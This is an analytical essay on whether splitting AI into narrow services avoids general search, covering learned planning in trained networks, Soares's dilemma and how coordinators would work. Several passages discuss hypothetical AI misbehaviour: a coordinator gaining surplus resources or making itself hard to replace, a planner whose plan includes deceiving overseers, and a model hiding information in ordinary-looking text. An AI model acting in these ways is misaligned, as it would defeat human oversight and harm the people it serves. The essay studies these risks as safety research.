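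In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, makes a related argument about computation. He contrasts working out the best answer to each problem as it arrives with learning from many solved examples to go straight from problem to answer. A traditional chess program does the first when it builds a tree of possible moves, while a network that has learned from millions of games does the second. He calls the second method amortised because the large amount of computation used in training is spread over all the later answers, each of which takes little computation. Many successful systems combine the two methods. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, used learned estimates to decide which moves its search should examine.

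*Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) extends the argument to general ability. A fully flexible planner keeps its world model, planning method and goal separate so that any of them can be exchanged. To be ready for any goal, it has to retain information that is irrelevant to the present one, and it cannot take shortcuts that work for only one task. Millidge concludes that doing one or a few things very well can require fairly few resources, but that full generality requires a prohibitive amount.

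This supports the hope for narrow services, because a developer who needs one task done has little reason to spend resources on the rest. But Millidge describes a sliding scale, on which a system can become somewhat more flexible by using somewhat more resources. He says the future will hold either a few general systems or a very large number of specialised ones, depending on how steeply the required resources rise with flexibility, and he does not claim to know how steep that rise is. His argument is also about complete generality, and a component could fall far short of that while still planning for goals its developers never considered.

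### One general method or a bundle of narrow ones

Both objections leave open what general ability consists of. The forum essay *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* sets out two possibilities. On the compact view, some methods work efficiently across real-world problems without being made up of narrower methods. On the ensemble view, no such efficient method exists, and what people call general intelligence is many narrow methods joined together. If the compact view is right, getting better at prediction in one field should carry over to others, whereas on the ensemble view a system mostly has to learn each field separately.

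The essay, which is presented as exploratory and unconfident, finds some support for the ensemble view in human perception. Damage to one region of the brain can leave people unable to tell faces apart while they still recognise objects, and a much rarer condition does the reverse. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. A fully general method for recognising faces would probably not narrow in this way. However, people born blind use the visual part of the brain for other purposes, such as reading braille, which suggests that the brain's learning method is less specialised than the abilities it usually produces.

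Perception is an imperfect analogy for planning, because evolution has had much longer to refine it than abstract reasoning. The ensemble view also helps the services argument less than it first appears to. Something has to choose among the narrow methods, combine their results and produce a new method when none of them fits. The essay includes these tasks in its description of an ensemble. A component that can produce a suitable method for an unfamiliar problem does much the same job as Wentworth's planner when it generates a new guide by relaxation. To gain from the ensemble view, developers would have to leave that component out of the individual services, and the choosing and combining would then have to happen elsewhere.

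### Search inside trained networks

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues gave theoretical arguments but no experiments, because they expected learned optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. Researchers can now examine some networks directly, using two main methods. A probe is a small program that tries to read a piece of information, such as a future move, from a network's internal activity. In an intervention, researchers change that activity and check whether the output changes. Only an intervention can show that the network uses the information.

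The clearest case of learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto target squares. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. A network learned to play by reinforcement learning, without a built-in planner or a description of how the game works. It solved 4.7% more levels when given extra time to process the opening position. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found signs that the network extended several plans at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and evaluated them as it went.

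Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the procedure. Parts of the network, which they call path channels, act like maps of the grid. High activity on a square means that a box there will later move in a particular direction. Other parts of the network lengthen these paths one square at a time. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values travel back along it and erase the last few steps, so an alternative can form. Stronger paths suppress weaker ones that conflict with them.

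To check that the path channels mattered, the researchers erased the information those channels had stored from earlier moves, and the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way reduced it by only 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels. The main findings also held in four more networks that the researchers had trained independently.

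This is a learned optimiser trained on a single narrow game, so a narrow subject does not by itself prevent search. The result fits the formula quite well, because Sokoban levels differ so much that a stored response to one is of little use in the next. But the search is as narrow as the game, so the services argument can accept a component like this. The network represents its plans as pushes on a grid, and nothing in the findings suggests it could plan anything else. The researchers did get a network trained on 10 by 10 boards to solve a 40 by 40 Sokoban level, by making the parts that lengthen paths 1.4 times stronger.

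Chess provides a closer test of Hubinger and colleagues' guess. Leela Chess Zero's network can choose a move in a single pass, without the hand-written search it usually runs with. Erik Jenner and colleagues showed in 2024 that the network represents later moves in some puzzles and that these representations affect its choice. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that it could process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play. How far it looked ahead varied greatly between positions.

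A network can also look ahead without using the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports cases in which Leela's learned preferences overrode its look-ahead. A network may therefore contain both a search and heuristics, and finding the search is not enough to tell which will decide the next move. Leela is also a favourable case for look-ahead, because networks of this kind learn by imitating the results of an explicit search.

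Language models are more relevant to services that write, design or advise, but the evidence on them is thinner. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied whether models plan without writing the plan down. They counted a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word both caused the model to produce that word later and shaped the words before it so that it would fit. In one test, models continued the phrase "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" correctly, a model has to anticipate "accountant".

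The researchers tested five Qwen-3 models. The two smallest always wrote "a", while the largest, with 14 billion parameters, got more than 80% of the cases that called for "an" right. Switching off the internal features that stood for the planned word made models do worse on these cases. Multiplying the features' activity by five made them do much better on cases they had got wrong. The models seldom planned far ahead, though. In rhyming couplets, the larger ones rhymed more than half the time, but the researchers found no sign that they built the second line around the rhyme.

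An earlier study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku found that, given a first line ending in "grab it", the model represented "rabbit" in advance, and this influenced the rest of the second line as well as the rhyme. Ma and Rui looked for something similar in three families of openly available models in *Where's the Plan?* (2026). In the largest models of each family, a probe could detect the coming rhyme at the line break, before the second line began.

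Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, this switched the ending to the other rhyme in up to 63% of trials. It had almost no effect in the largest Qwen and Llama models they tested. Those models represented the rhyme at the line break but still relied on the last word of the first line. With a probe alone, all of these models would have seemed to be planning.

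Choosing a rhyme in advance is much narrower than general search, and none of these experiments shows a language model comparing plans for an unfamiliar goal within a single pass. The experiments also cover models much smaller than the leading ones, on tasks the researchers chose because they were simple enough to analyse. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a substantial gap between explaining a behaviour in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and explaining planning in the most advanced systems. So the lack of evidence for general search inside language models is only weak evidence that they do not contain it.

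### Reasoning in writing

A language model can spread its planning over many passes, because it produces text one piece at a time and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. If it writes down three ways to cross a river, it can then write about the drawbacks of each and choose one. Researchers call such text a chain of thought. Each step can use the results of all the steps before it, so the whole answer can involve more steps in sequence than the network could perform in one pass.

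Hubinger and colleagues expected the ability to save and recall information to make learned search more likely. Millidge distinguished search within one pass from search across several, and described chain of thought as a very basic form of planning. This considerably weakens Vendrov's objection. Although a transformer cannot loop within a pass, it can repeat a procedure, return to a rejected option, and apply the same method to each subproblem if it reads its own notes.

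A component can also do general search even if its network contains no search procedure. Each pass through the network might only use heuristics to continue the text sensibly, while over many passes the model writes out alternatives and picks one. A user can give such a model a new goal by typing it. This counts as general search whether the model compares the alternatives inside the network or in the text it writes.

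Developers can therefore sometimes observe the search directly by reading whether a service compared several plans, which is far easier than tracing activity through a network. The text may be incomplete, however, because a model can also plan without writing the plan down, as the experiments with "an accountant" show. Millidge also raised the possibility that a model could hide information in ordinary-looking text for its own later use.

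Millidge's point about computation still applies, because written reasoning takes time and processing for every answer. A service that sorts a million invoices a day has good reason to answer without writing out its reasoning first. Developers can have a slower model reason through many examples, then train a faster one on its answers. This is also amortisation, and it works best when the same kinds of problem recur. A service that designs something new for each client may have few repeated problems to learn from.

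The larger change is that a service no longer has to learn to search from scratch. Many developers start from a foundation model, which is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. If that model can already reason in writing, training a service only has to direct that ability to the service's task. In the invented example, suppose this reduces the training effort needed for each bit of search from 100 bits to 10. Search is then a better use of training effort than tuning whenever *N* exceeds 10. Each of the twenty services can use its budget of 500 to learn the full 50 bits of search, which gives it 50 bits per situation instead of the 10 it would get from tuning alone. The single system gets 59.5, so the services nearly match it, but only because they all now search.

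## Whether a narrow task stays narrow in a varied world

Starting from a foundation model makes search easier to learn, but training a service will favour search only where the task rewards it. Splitting a project fixes what each component has to deliver but doesn't limit what that component will encounter. For example, a customs service might only have to decide whether a parcel can enter the country, but the parcel could contain almost anything. Residual generality is the variety and novelty that a component must still handle after the split. If residual generality stays high, the component may need general search, even if its job looked modest.

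### Three senses of "narrow"

A task can be narrow in its output, in the knowledge it needs, or in the range of situations it involves. The customs service's output is very narrow because it answers yes or no. Playing tic-tac-toe needs hardly any knowledge beyond the rules. Reading postcodes on envelopes involves a narrow range of situations because, although handwriting varies, one method of recognising characters works for nearly all of it.

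Only the range of situations a task covers bears directly on whether training favours search, because the formula for when it does depends on how many situations need different responses. Neither a short output nor a small stock of knowledge limits that number. The question "Will this bridge stand for a century?" takes one word to answer, but the answer can be hard to find. A doctor who recognises a rash at a glance may draw on extensive knowledge without comparing any options.

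| Task | Output | Knowledge needed | Situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | One of nine squares | The rules | A few thousand, all known in advance |
| One long maze | A route | The map | One |
| Translation | A text | Almost unlimited | Endless, but with much in common |
| Predicting people | A choice or a score | Wide | Varied, and people adapt |
| Forecasting the effects of a new technology | A short report | Wide | Each largely new |

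### Games and mazes

Tic-tac-toe can be played without search because it has so few positions. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds a nought or a cross, so there are at most 3^9 = 19,683 arrangements, and the rules exclude most of them. A model could store the right move for every position in a table. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues point out in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* that such a model can never be a learned optimiser, because it only looks up answers.

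In the discussion of that post, one reader described a game with rules almost as short. Each turn, the player adds A or B to a string of characters. A hash function, a program that scrambles its input unpredictably, then replaces the string with a new one. After ten turns, the player wins if the first binary digit of the string is 1.

If the game always starts from an empty string, the player can face only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 positions, and a table can cover them all. If it starts from a random string, no table is large enough, and the player can't tell which letter is better just by looking at the string. A player who doesn't calculate wins half the time. One who works out both possible results of the last turn wins three-quarters of the time, and one who compares all four possible results of the last two turns wins 15 times out of 16. The two versions have the same output and need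 the same knowledge. Search adds nothing in the first version but is indispensable in the second, solely because the second has a wider range of starting positions.

The reader was answering someone who believed that a large enough bundle of heuristics could reach any level of performance. That person conceded the point about the game but said the claim was about realistic tasks, and admitted having no definition of "realistic". Real work usually offers more clues than a scrambled string. The game shows that a task with short rules and a one-letter answer can still require search, but not how often ordinary jobs are like that.

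Even training on a single long maze, where there is only one situation, might produce a general solver if the solver is more compact than the route. Suppose each junction offers two ways on, so recording the right one takes one bit, and a program that can solve any maze takes 4,000 bits. Once the route passes more than 4,000 junctions, the general program is shorter than the list of turns. Training that favoured short solutions strongly enough would then produce a service that could solve every maze, although its developers wanted it to solve only one.

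In practice this pressure may be weak. A network with hundreds of millions of parameters can easily store a few thousand turns, and recalling them takes less computation than solving the maze again. Even if the general solver appeared, it would work only on mazes, so it would be no more of a problem for the services argument than the network that learned to plan in Sokoban.

### Translation and unlimited knowledge

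Translation has a narrow output but draws on almost unlimited knowledge, and Drexler expects the divisions within a translation system to be soft. The part that handles books on the history of chemistry would do better with access to what other parts have learned about chemistry and history, so developers would draw the boundaries for efficiency, not to limit the knowledge available to any part. Developers also don't need a formal definition of translation, because the training data and the measure of success define the task implicitly.

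New sentences share a grammar with old ones, which weakens the pressure towards search, and evidence from Google's multilingual system suggests that they share more than grammar. Researchers found that the network's internal representations of sentences with the same meaning in different languages lay close together, and well apart from those of sentences with other meanings. Drexler takes this as a sign that the network represents meaning in a form largely independent of language. If so, a new sentence is mostly a new combination of familiar elements, and the same learned method can handle nearly all new sentences.

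That inference has limits, because the clustering doesn't show how the network gets from a meaning to a sentence. Some passages also require search. People usually translate a pun or a rhyming poem by trying several versions and keeping the best. But this is search over phrasings, which a translator can do without being able to plan a journey or a legal defence.

Drexler thinks a wide range of other tasks could follow the same pattern, though he calls how wide an open question. He expects broad knowledge to be useful, and not threatening in itself, in tasks from driving cars to engineering a city's transport system. These two tasks differ greatly in residual generality. Most car journeys resemble millions of earlier ones, whereas a transport plan has to fit one city's rivers, debts, old tunnels and elections, so another city's plan can't be reused unchanged. Both services might have the same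 knowledge of streets and people, but the planning service would have much more use for general search. Translation is therefore good evidence that broad knowledge can serve a bounded task, but weak evidence that bounded tasks in general need no general search.

### Predicting people

People plan, so a service that predicts them may have to work out their plans. To forecast a rival firm's bid for a contract, for example, a service may do best by considering what bid would suit that firm. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system able to reason about optimisation could probably reuse the same machinery to do optimisation of its own. They add that tasks that are not explicitly about people could also favour this ability. People produce much of the data on which developers train AI systems, and modelling the people may help a system predict the data.

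One reader tested this claim by replacing "optimisation" with other words. A system that can reason about photosynthesis can't photosynthesise, but one that can reason about arithmetic might be able to do arithmetic, though proving general facts about numbers may take different machinery from adding them up. Planning seems closer to arithmetic, because a predicted plan is itself a plan. A security service that foresees a burglar coming through the skylight has found a way into the building. But it could instead predict burglaries from records of which doors and windows burglars usually try, and for most buildings that would be good enough.

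One participant defended the argument but called it speculative. They expected it to matter most for distinctly human work, such as judging criminal cases or writing fiction, and agreed that it probably didn't apply to most objectives.

Drexler's report proposes a service of this kind as a safety measure. The service would learn from news, history, fiction, court records and moral philosophy to predict whether people approve of an action, and other systems would use it to check their plans. Drexler points out that predicting whether people would approve of an event is different from predicting the event. The service can judge how people would feel about emptying a reservoir during a drought without working out what the town would do next. He also accepts that the difficulty varies enormously, since the criteria for approval may be fairly simple for a self-driving car but intractable for tasks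 with broad effects on human affairs. The output and the source of knowledge are the same in both cases, but the broader tasks have far more residual generality.

Another reader extended the point about human planning to any system that has to succeed among other systems pursuing their own ends. A bank's fraud detector, for example, only has to accept or reject each payment, but criminals notice which payments it rejects and try something else. Its success therefore makes old cases a worse guide to new ones. Developers can retrain it each month, so that the training program does the adapting, but between updates the detector has to deal with tricks that nobody has yet labelled as fraud.

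### Forecasting without precedents

Rohin Shah suggested, in a discussion with Drexler's critics and supporters, that some services could help people manage the effects of AI, for example by advising on how disruptive a new technology would be. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, asked how anyone would build such a service. There would be few past cases to learn from, and they would be hard to generalise to new technologies in new social conditions. A system based on narrow methods could easily overlook what was new about a case and give a wrong answer.

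The service could instead be built on a general-purpose reasoner, but Dai thought that such a reasoner could also replace many of the separate services, so the world would already have moved beyond the services model. People would also have no clear way to know whether to trust its forecasts. Shah admitted that he could not really explain how to build the service. He based his confidence on the broader observation that AI systems had kept taking on more complex tasks one domain at a time.

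Forecasting a technology has very high residual generality, because a forecast is valuable for what earlier cases do not reveal. The task still looks narrow on a project plan, since the product is a few pages on a stated question. A service trained on railways, telephones and antibiotics would have learned from technologies that differed in almost every respect.

Search might not help a forecasting service either. In the discussion of Hubinger and colleagues' post, one reader pointed out that search works well in new conditions only if a system can identify the options, predict their consequences and judge how good those consequences are. A forecaster has most trouble predicting consequences, and comparing a thousand scenarios helps little if it cannot tell which are plausible. So a task with high residual generality may produce a service with general search, or it may produce one that does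 the task badly.

### Soares's dilemma

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the later name of the Singularity Institute), put these two outcomes to Drexler as a general dilemma in July 2022. He wrote it as a reply to an imaginary Drexler and warned that he might be misrepresenting the real one. If people split AI into separate services, or silos, he expected one of two results. Either the silos would miss the heart of intelligence and be irrelevant, or one of them would contain enough artificial general intelligence to raise the whole alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend. He gave this in a sentence, and the steps behind it seem to be these:

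1. The jobs that matter most require an ability to deal with situations nobody prepared for.
2. That ability cannot be divided into harmless portions, so either one silo has it or none does.
3. If none has it, the silos cannot do those jobs.
4. If one has it, that silo is as hard to align as a monolithic agent.

Soares links general ability to alignment through what he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that at some point a system's abilities will start working in many new domains, while the goals that training gave it will carry over much less well. He also expects much of the improvement to come from outside training, just as most of humanity's technical knowledge accumulated in culture and textbooks rather than in genes. A service that improved this way could outgrow the task its developers trained it for. Soares was summarising his views on a dozen research plans and said he was not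 giving full arguments for them.

Translation and driving are valuable and seem to need little of the ability Soares describes, so the dilemma cannot cover all useful work. He was asking whether people with narrow services could perform a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to protect the world from dangerous AI built by others. Nobody has done this before, and it would probably involve technologies that do not yet exist. His first step is plausible for work like that. But the services argument also has to cover the ordinary work that makes up most of an economy, and for that work the first step needs much more support than he gives it.

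### Whether generality is all or nothing

In 2023 Thane Ruthenis, another writer on AI alignment, gave a longer defence of the claim that the ability cannot be divided. He argued that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. His main analogy is Turing-completeness. A machine is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Even a very simple machine can be Turing-complete, and one that falls just short is different in kind, because there are computations it can never do.

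Ruthenis thinks that human thought has crossed a similar threshold. People can form a mental model of any system that has rules, then treat the whole system as a single object in a larger model. They can treat thousands of traders as a market, or a sequence of chess moves as a strategy. The world seems to require this ability, since the rules at one level are hard to predict from the rules at another. Nobody could work out from chemistry what politics will be like. He considers general intelligence to be the procedure for planning with any such model, including one just invented.

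He therefore concludes that developers cannot confine general intelligence to one subject. A mathematics service would be less narrow and safe than it looks, because the branches of mathematics deal with objects that behave in completely different ways. A system that could invent a new branch would have to form and navigate new concepts. It would then have the basic machinery for inventing concepts about anything else, including how to deceive people, and a system without that machinery would be of little use.

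Readers objected that the Turing analogy supports the opposite conclusion. Computers crossed that threshold decades ago, and programmers have often combined them with planning methods that are completely general in theory. Those planners have achieved much less than their generality would suggest because they are inefficient, and efficiency comes in degrees. One reader observed that some programming languages can express any computation but are so awkward that nobody would choose to work in them. People may be only just over the threshold themselves, since a person needs years of education to become a physicist.

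Another reader found it strange to score GPT-4, the most capable language model of that time, at zero for general intelligence, and suggested a geometric series as a model that allows for both gradual growth and a sharp change. The sum 1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … equals 1/(1 − *r*) when *r* is between 0 and 1. It is 2 when *r* is 0.5, 5 when *r* is 0.8 and 10 when *r* is 0.9, and it grows without limit as *r* approaches 1. If *r* stands for how much each insight contributes to the next, a system can have considerable general ability well before its progress speeds up sharply.

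Ruthenis partly allows for degrees. He says that a system's general component might at first have little computing power and leave most decisions to heuristics, so the system would behave much like one without it. He also says that a system could in principle do without the component if it contained a vast tree of problem-solving methods, from solving one kind of equation up to "do mathematical reasoning", with blanks to fill in for each new problem. He thought the language models of 2023 worked like this. If the world contained a finite number of fundamentally different types of problem, a large enough tree would cover them all, though he considered this approach extremely inefficient.

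That concession matters more to the services argument than whether a threshold exists. A service only needs a tree that covers its own task. Even if general intelligence is all or nothing, a tax service can manage without it as long as tax returns continue to involve the kinds of problems it has methods for. Ruthenis's example of the mathematician works because it requires a new branch of mathematics. A service that checked proofs or solved standard equations would face much less novelty and still be useful.

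### Drexler's reply and davidad's

Two people who favour dividing AI into parts have answered Soares, and neither claims that the parts would lack general intelligence. One of them, who writes as davidad and is a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, proposed building AI systems in stages in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. One stage would assemble a formal model of the relevant science, and the next would search for engineering solutions that software could check against formal specifications. In the later discussion, davidad quoted the dilemma and accepted that the engineering stage would be the silo with enough general intelligence to worry about, but he said the specifications and checks would keep it directed at the right objective. In March 2024 he marked the proposal as largely outdated and superseded by a later research programme,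 Safeguarded AI.

Drexler replied in the same discussion, which also includes an enthusiastic endorsement in Soares's name that GPT-3.5 generated from a sample of his criticism. Drexler attributes the dilemma to "GTP-Nate", as if a model had written that too, but Soares wrote it himself in a July 2022 post.

Drexler replied that his critic had confused the services model with a separate argument, that people can prevent very capable AI systems from conspiring with one another. He said that argument does not assume that intelligence has to be limited. This remark is about conspiracy, so it does not alone show what he thinks of services, but in his 2019 report he also limits a service's task and not its intelligence. He therefore rejects the last step of the dilemma, that a highly intelligent silo brings the whole alignment problem with it. His defence depends on bounded goals, so it would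 be unaffected if the silo searched very generally.

He has also objected to the word "superintelligences" because it treats intelligence as a thing, like a mind, when it is a property, like the capacity to solve problems. On this view, asking which silo contains the intelligence is misleading, since every silo can have some capacity to solve its own problems. That gives him a reason to doubt that the ability is indivisible, although a property can also have a threshold, as Turing-completeness does.

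Drexler answered the charge of irrelevance by arguing that systems a critic would call weak could still excel at engineering design, strategic planning and mock attacks on a defence, if each job had limits on its time and resources. People could use them to build strong physical defences before any more dangerous system arrived. This is a good answer to the charge, but design and strategic planning are among the tasks with the most residual generality, so the services that are useful in this way are also the most likely to contain general search.

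### Rare cases and new ones

The objection therefore holds only for some tasks, depending less on how unusual the situations are than on whether anyone has met them before. If a motorist would encounter a loose horse on a motorway once in 200 years of driving, a fleet of a million self-driving cars would record about 5,000 such encounters a year. Developers can pool these records, so the next version of the system can have a learned response to an event that most drivers never see, and it needs to search for a response only when a situation is new to the whole fleet.

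Pooling experience works for driving, translation, reading X-rays, sorting invoices and most other jobs that many copies of a system do many times. Soares's dilemma fails for these tasks because the services are useful and can get by with heuristics and limited search. Pooling helps little with forecasting a new technology, planning a particular city's transport, founding a branch of mathematics or outwitting an opponent who studies the service's habits. Much of the value in these tasks lies in the part without precedent. A component that does them well on its own will probably need something close to general search, even if its output is a single page.

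Many jobs combine routine cases with a few unfamiliar ones. Nearly all the parcels a customs service handles may be clothes, books and telephones, with an occasional object that fits no category. Drexler suggests that a service should ask for human advice when it expects people to care about a decision but is unsure whether they would approve. The customs service could then stay simple, provided it can recognise an object it does not understand, which is much easier than deciding what to do with it. But someone or something else then has to make that decision, so the need for generality moves to whatever coordinates the services.

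## Who decides which system does what next

Suppose the customs service stops a parcel containing a tank of live coral. It cannot classify the contents, so it passes the case to the coordinator. Nobody has arranged the next steps in advance, so the coordinator has to infer that coral may be a protected species, find one system that can identify it and another that can determine which permits apply, and get someone to keep the animals alive in the meantime.

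When a task is new, the coordinator has to split it, choose a system for each part, and change the plan if a part fails. Coordination is itself a task, and it has more residual generality than any other in the system. A good split can mean that the translator never has to deal with tax law, but the coordinator faces every situation that the whole system faces. If the services handle routine cases themselves and pass on the rest, a larger share of the cases that reach the coordinator will be unfamiliar.

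The number of possible plans also grows quickly. With 100 services, there are 100^5, or ten billion, ways to fill a sequence of five steps, and nearly all of them are useless. A familiar project can reuse a plan that worked before, but for an unfamiliar one the coordinator has to find a good sequence that nobody has used, which is a job for general search. So the claim that combining services needs no general search is hardest to defend for new tasks.

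### Where the search for a plan takes place

| Coordinator | Where the search for a plan happens | What happens when a plan fails unexpectedly |
|---|---|---|
| A person | In the person's head, during the job | The person thinks of another plan |
| Fixed code | In the programmer's head, before the first job | The program stops, or continues with a plan that no longer fits |
| A model | In the model's network or its written reasoning, during the job | The model produces another plan, which may be good or bad |

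Fixed code needs no general search while it runs. The program that solved the million-move Towers of Hanoi puzzle worked this way, because the researchers had already decided that each move would be one step. A company can likewise pay its invoices with a program that always has one service read the invoice, another compare it with the order, and a third make the payment. The programmer can add branches for foreseeable problems, such as a missing order number. But a programmer must plan each new kind of job first, so fixed code suits work that recurs often enough to justify the effort.

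If a person coordinates the systems, that person can handle new tasks, with some delay, and no AI system has to do general search. Drexler expects people to keep control of strategy. He accepts that speed will favour automatic decisions in missile defence and financial trading, but he argues that quality matters more than speed in long-term planning. A strategy can also provide for fast reactions in advance. American planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, for example, and it allows for an immediate counterstrike. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options instead, and a person in a hurry could choose among them in moments.

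When a person chooses among options, something still has to generate them. If a planning system drafts five complete plans for a bridge and the mayor picks one, the system has done most of the searching. The mayor's choice matters a great deal for who controls the outcome, but it doesn't remove the general searcher. Removing it would require a person to come up with the plans as well as choose among them.

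### Matching tasks to services

In Drexler's most detailed proposal for automatic coordination, choosing a service is a kind of lookup. The proposal relies on embeddings, the lists of numbers that neural networks use to represent things such as sentences, photographs and products. Training adjusts the numbers so that similar things have similar lists. Each list can be treated as a position in a space, where two photographs of cats lie much closer to each other than to a photograph of a bridge. Drexler suggests training a network to place tasks and services in the same space, so that each task lands near the services that do it well.

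A toy version might have three dimensions, for how much a task concerns text, images and medicine. A request to find a fracture in a scan of a dog's leg could have the position (0, 0.6, 0.8). To compare the request with a service, the program multiplies the matching numbers in their two positions and adds the results. If the squares of the numbers in each position add up to 1, as they do here, the total is a standard measure called cosine similarity.

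| Service | Position | Similarity to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Translating novels | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Translating medical records | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.48 |
| Sorting holiday photographs | (0, 1, 0) | 0.60 |
| Reading human X-rays | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 |

The request goes to the X-ray service, even though nobody listed dogs among its tasks. Real embeddings have tens to thousands of dimensions, and training determines what they represent. A position could also reflect the kind of output a client wants or how quickly they need it.

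Drexler pictures the services as tiles covering this space. A broad service is a large tile, and a gap between tiles is a task that no service can yet do. The lookup is fast, and he cites an algorithm that could find 100 near neighbours among more than ten million positions within milliseconds on one processor. When a request falls into a gap, it goes to a system that trains a new service, so the first request of that kind takes extra time, data and computation. If that system fails too, the request goes to still broader and slower research systems, which can try new network designs and training methods. Drexler thinks the picture would remain useful even if some other technique matched tasks and services better.

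This is a good way to choose a service. The program compares services by a single fixed measure and makes no plan, so it needs no general search. But it only works once a task is small enough for one service to cover. Getting the dog to walk again may take a scan, an operation and months of exercises, and the right order depends on what the scan shows. A single service can cover all of this only if someone has built it, and Drexler expects high-level services to work by delegating tasks and coordinating narrower services. The high-level service then has to split the task, and we can't explain how it does that by pointing to lookup.

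A program could also store plans that had worked and reuse the one closest to a new request. That would work for a vet who sees lame dogs every week. For the coral, the closest stored plan might be one for tropical fish, and the program could not tell from the similarity score that coral needs a different permit.

### Dividing the coordinator itself

Drexler's other answer is that coordination is also a service, which can consist of smaller services. He applies this to biomedical research, in reply to Soares's example of a superintelligent system that, told to cure cancer, may steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler finds it hard to imagine developers treating cancer research as one task for one system to learn. That research includes inventing techniques, running experiments, modelling cells, managing projects and allocating money, and patients, doctors, regulators and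 legislatures have a say in it. Different systems could automate the technical and managerial jobs. For example, a system that allocated money would compare research proposals by their technical merit and their benefits and harms to people.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo accepted that developers could train many services to care only about their current task, but he found this much less clear for an overseer that allocates the other services on a large scale. The overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and superhuman planning to combine services well for arbitrary new tasks. It would probably also need arbitrarily long episodes to carry out and monitor complex plans.

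An episode is the period of activity over which developers score a system in training. A translation system's episode can end when it finishes a passage. If developers trained a coordinator on whether its bridges were eventually built, an episode might last ten years. Training would then reward anything the coordinator did in the first year that helped in the tenth, such as obtaining more money than the project needed or making itself hard to replace. General search and long-term goals are separate properties, but a coordinator trained this way could easily acquire both. Ngo pointed out that if it pursued goals of its own, it could use all the other services to achieve them.

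He guessed that Drexler would propose dividing the overseer into bounded services too, and that the real disagreement would then be about how well a divided overseer could compete. One service might propose ways to split the bridge project, another might estimate the cost of each, and a third might look for flaws. Fixed code would then pick the proposal with the best score. Each service would finish within minutes, and expert reviewers could score its work straight away, so none would need a ten-year episode. This is a strong reply to the worry about long-term goals, although plans that impress reviewers do not always work.

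This reply is weaker on search. Together, these programs generate possible plans, compare them and pick one by how well it meets a goal, so the system as a whole searches even if no single program does. The service that proposes the splits also has to find sensible ways to divide any project a client brings, so it needs much of a general planner's ability, even if other programs make the final choice.

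Rohin Shah expected people across the field to build new services by combining existing ones, only one or two levels at a time, which would keep each planning problem small. Once a service for reading X-rays works, whoever builds a diagnosis service can use it without planning how to read an X-ray. The diagnosis service can then become part of something larger. This gradual approach would leave any coordinator with less to work out, but it would help least with projects so unusual that nobody has built the services they would combine.

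### The plan maker and the plan executor

Drexler had argued that a monolithic agent would be harder to build than a set of services. Wei Dai asked Shah what would happen if someone connected a planning service to the rest, and why people could not build a monolithic agent by simply joining services together. Shah replied that bounded services joined in a straightforward way would not produce a system that optimised for the long term.

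Shah gave an example in which two programs share an arbitrary long-term task. A plan maker thinks for an hour and returns a plan, and a plan executor takes a partly completed plan and carries out the next step. Both do bounded work, so both could be services. Shah said the pair would be generally intelligent but would not have convergent instrumental goals, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown.

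Dai asked why being bounded would stop the plan maker from returning a harmful plan. If asked to cure cancer, it might devise a plan that caused human extinction and included steps for deceiving anyone who might interfere. A person who read the plan could reject it. But Dai was imagining someone who wanted a powerful system as quickly as possible, and who might therefore remove whatever made the plans suitable for human readers and optimise the planner to write directly for the executor.

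Shah conceded he had said the wrong thing. He said the dangerous subgoals would still exist, but "one level up", in the plan instead of in the service that wrote it. He felt this was a different and easier problem, though he could not really say why.

The concession shows that limiting how long a planner runs does not limit how far into the future its plans reach. In an afternoon, a person can write a will that controls a family's money for fifty years. Shah's example also does not avoid general search. Dividing the coordinator in two leaves all the search in the plan maker, and a program that can plan any long-term task is by definition a general searcher.

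The planner and executor look even more like one agent when they repair plans. Suppose a step fails and the executor sends the unfinished plan back for another hour of planning. After a hundred such rounds, the two programs may have spent months pursuing the same goal, although no run of the planner lasted more than an hour. Neither program has to store the goal between runs, because it is written in the plan.

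It is unclear whether a plan maker would return a plan like the one Dai feared. That depends on how it generates and scores plans, and one trained on ordinary medical research might never produce such a plan. Getting its plan used also need not be one of the plan maker's goals. Its hour ends either way, so it may have no reason to protect itself or make the plan persuasive. Shah later added that Drexler was arguing against agents whose training directs the whole system towards one long-term goal, whereas this pair's aim would depend on each request. He thought this was a marked difference but agreed that it did not clearly solve any major problem.

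### Coordinators in use

When Shah and Dai had this exchange in 2019, a planner that could take on almost any request was hypothetical. Developers can now put a language model in that role. Anthropic distinguishes between workflows, in which code written in advance determines the steps, and agents, in which the model directs its own steps. A workflow for customer complaints might have one model sort each message, another draft a reply and another check it, always in that order. The programmer has done the planning, so fixed code coordinates the workflow even when every step uses a model.

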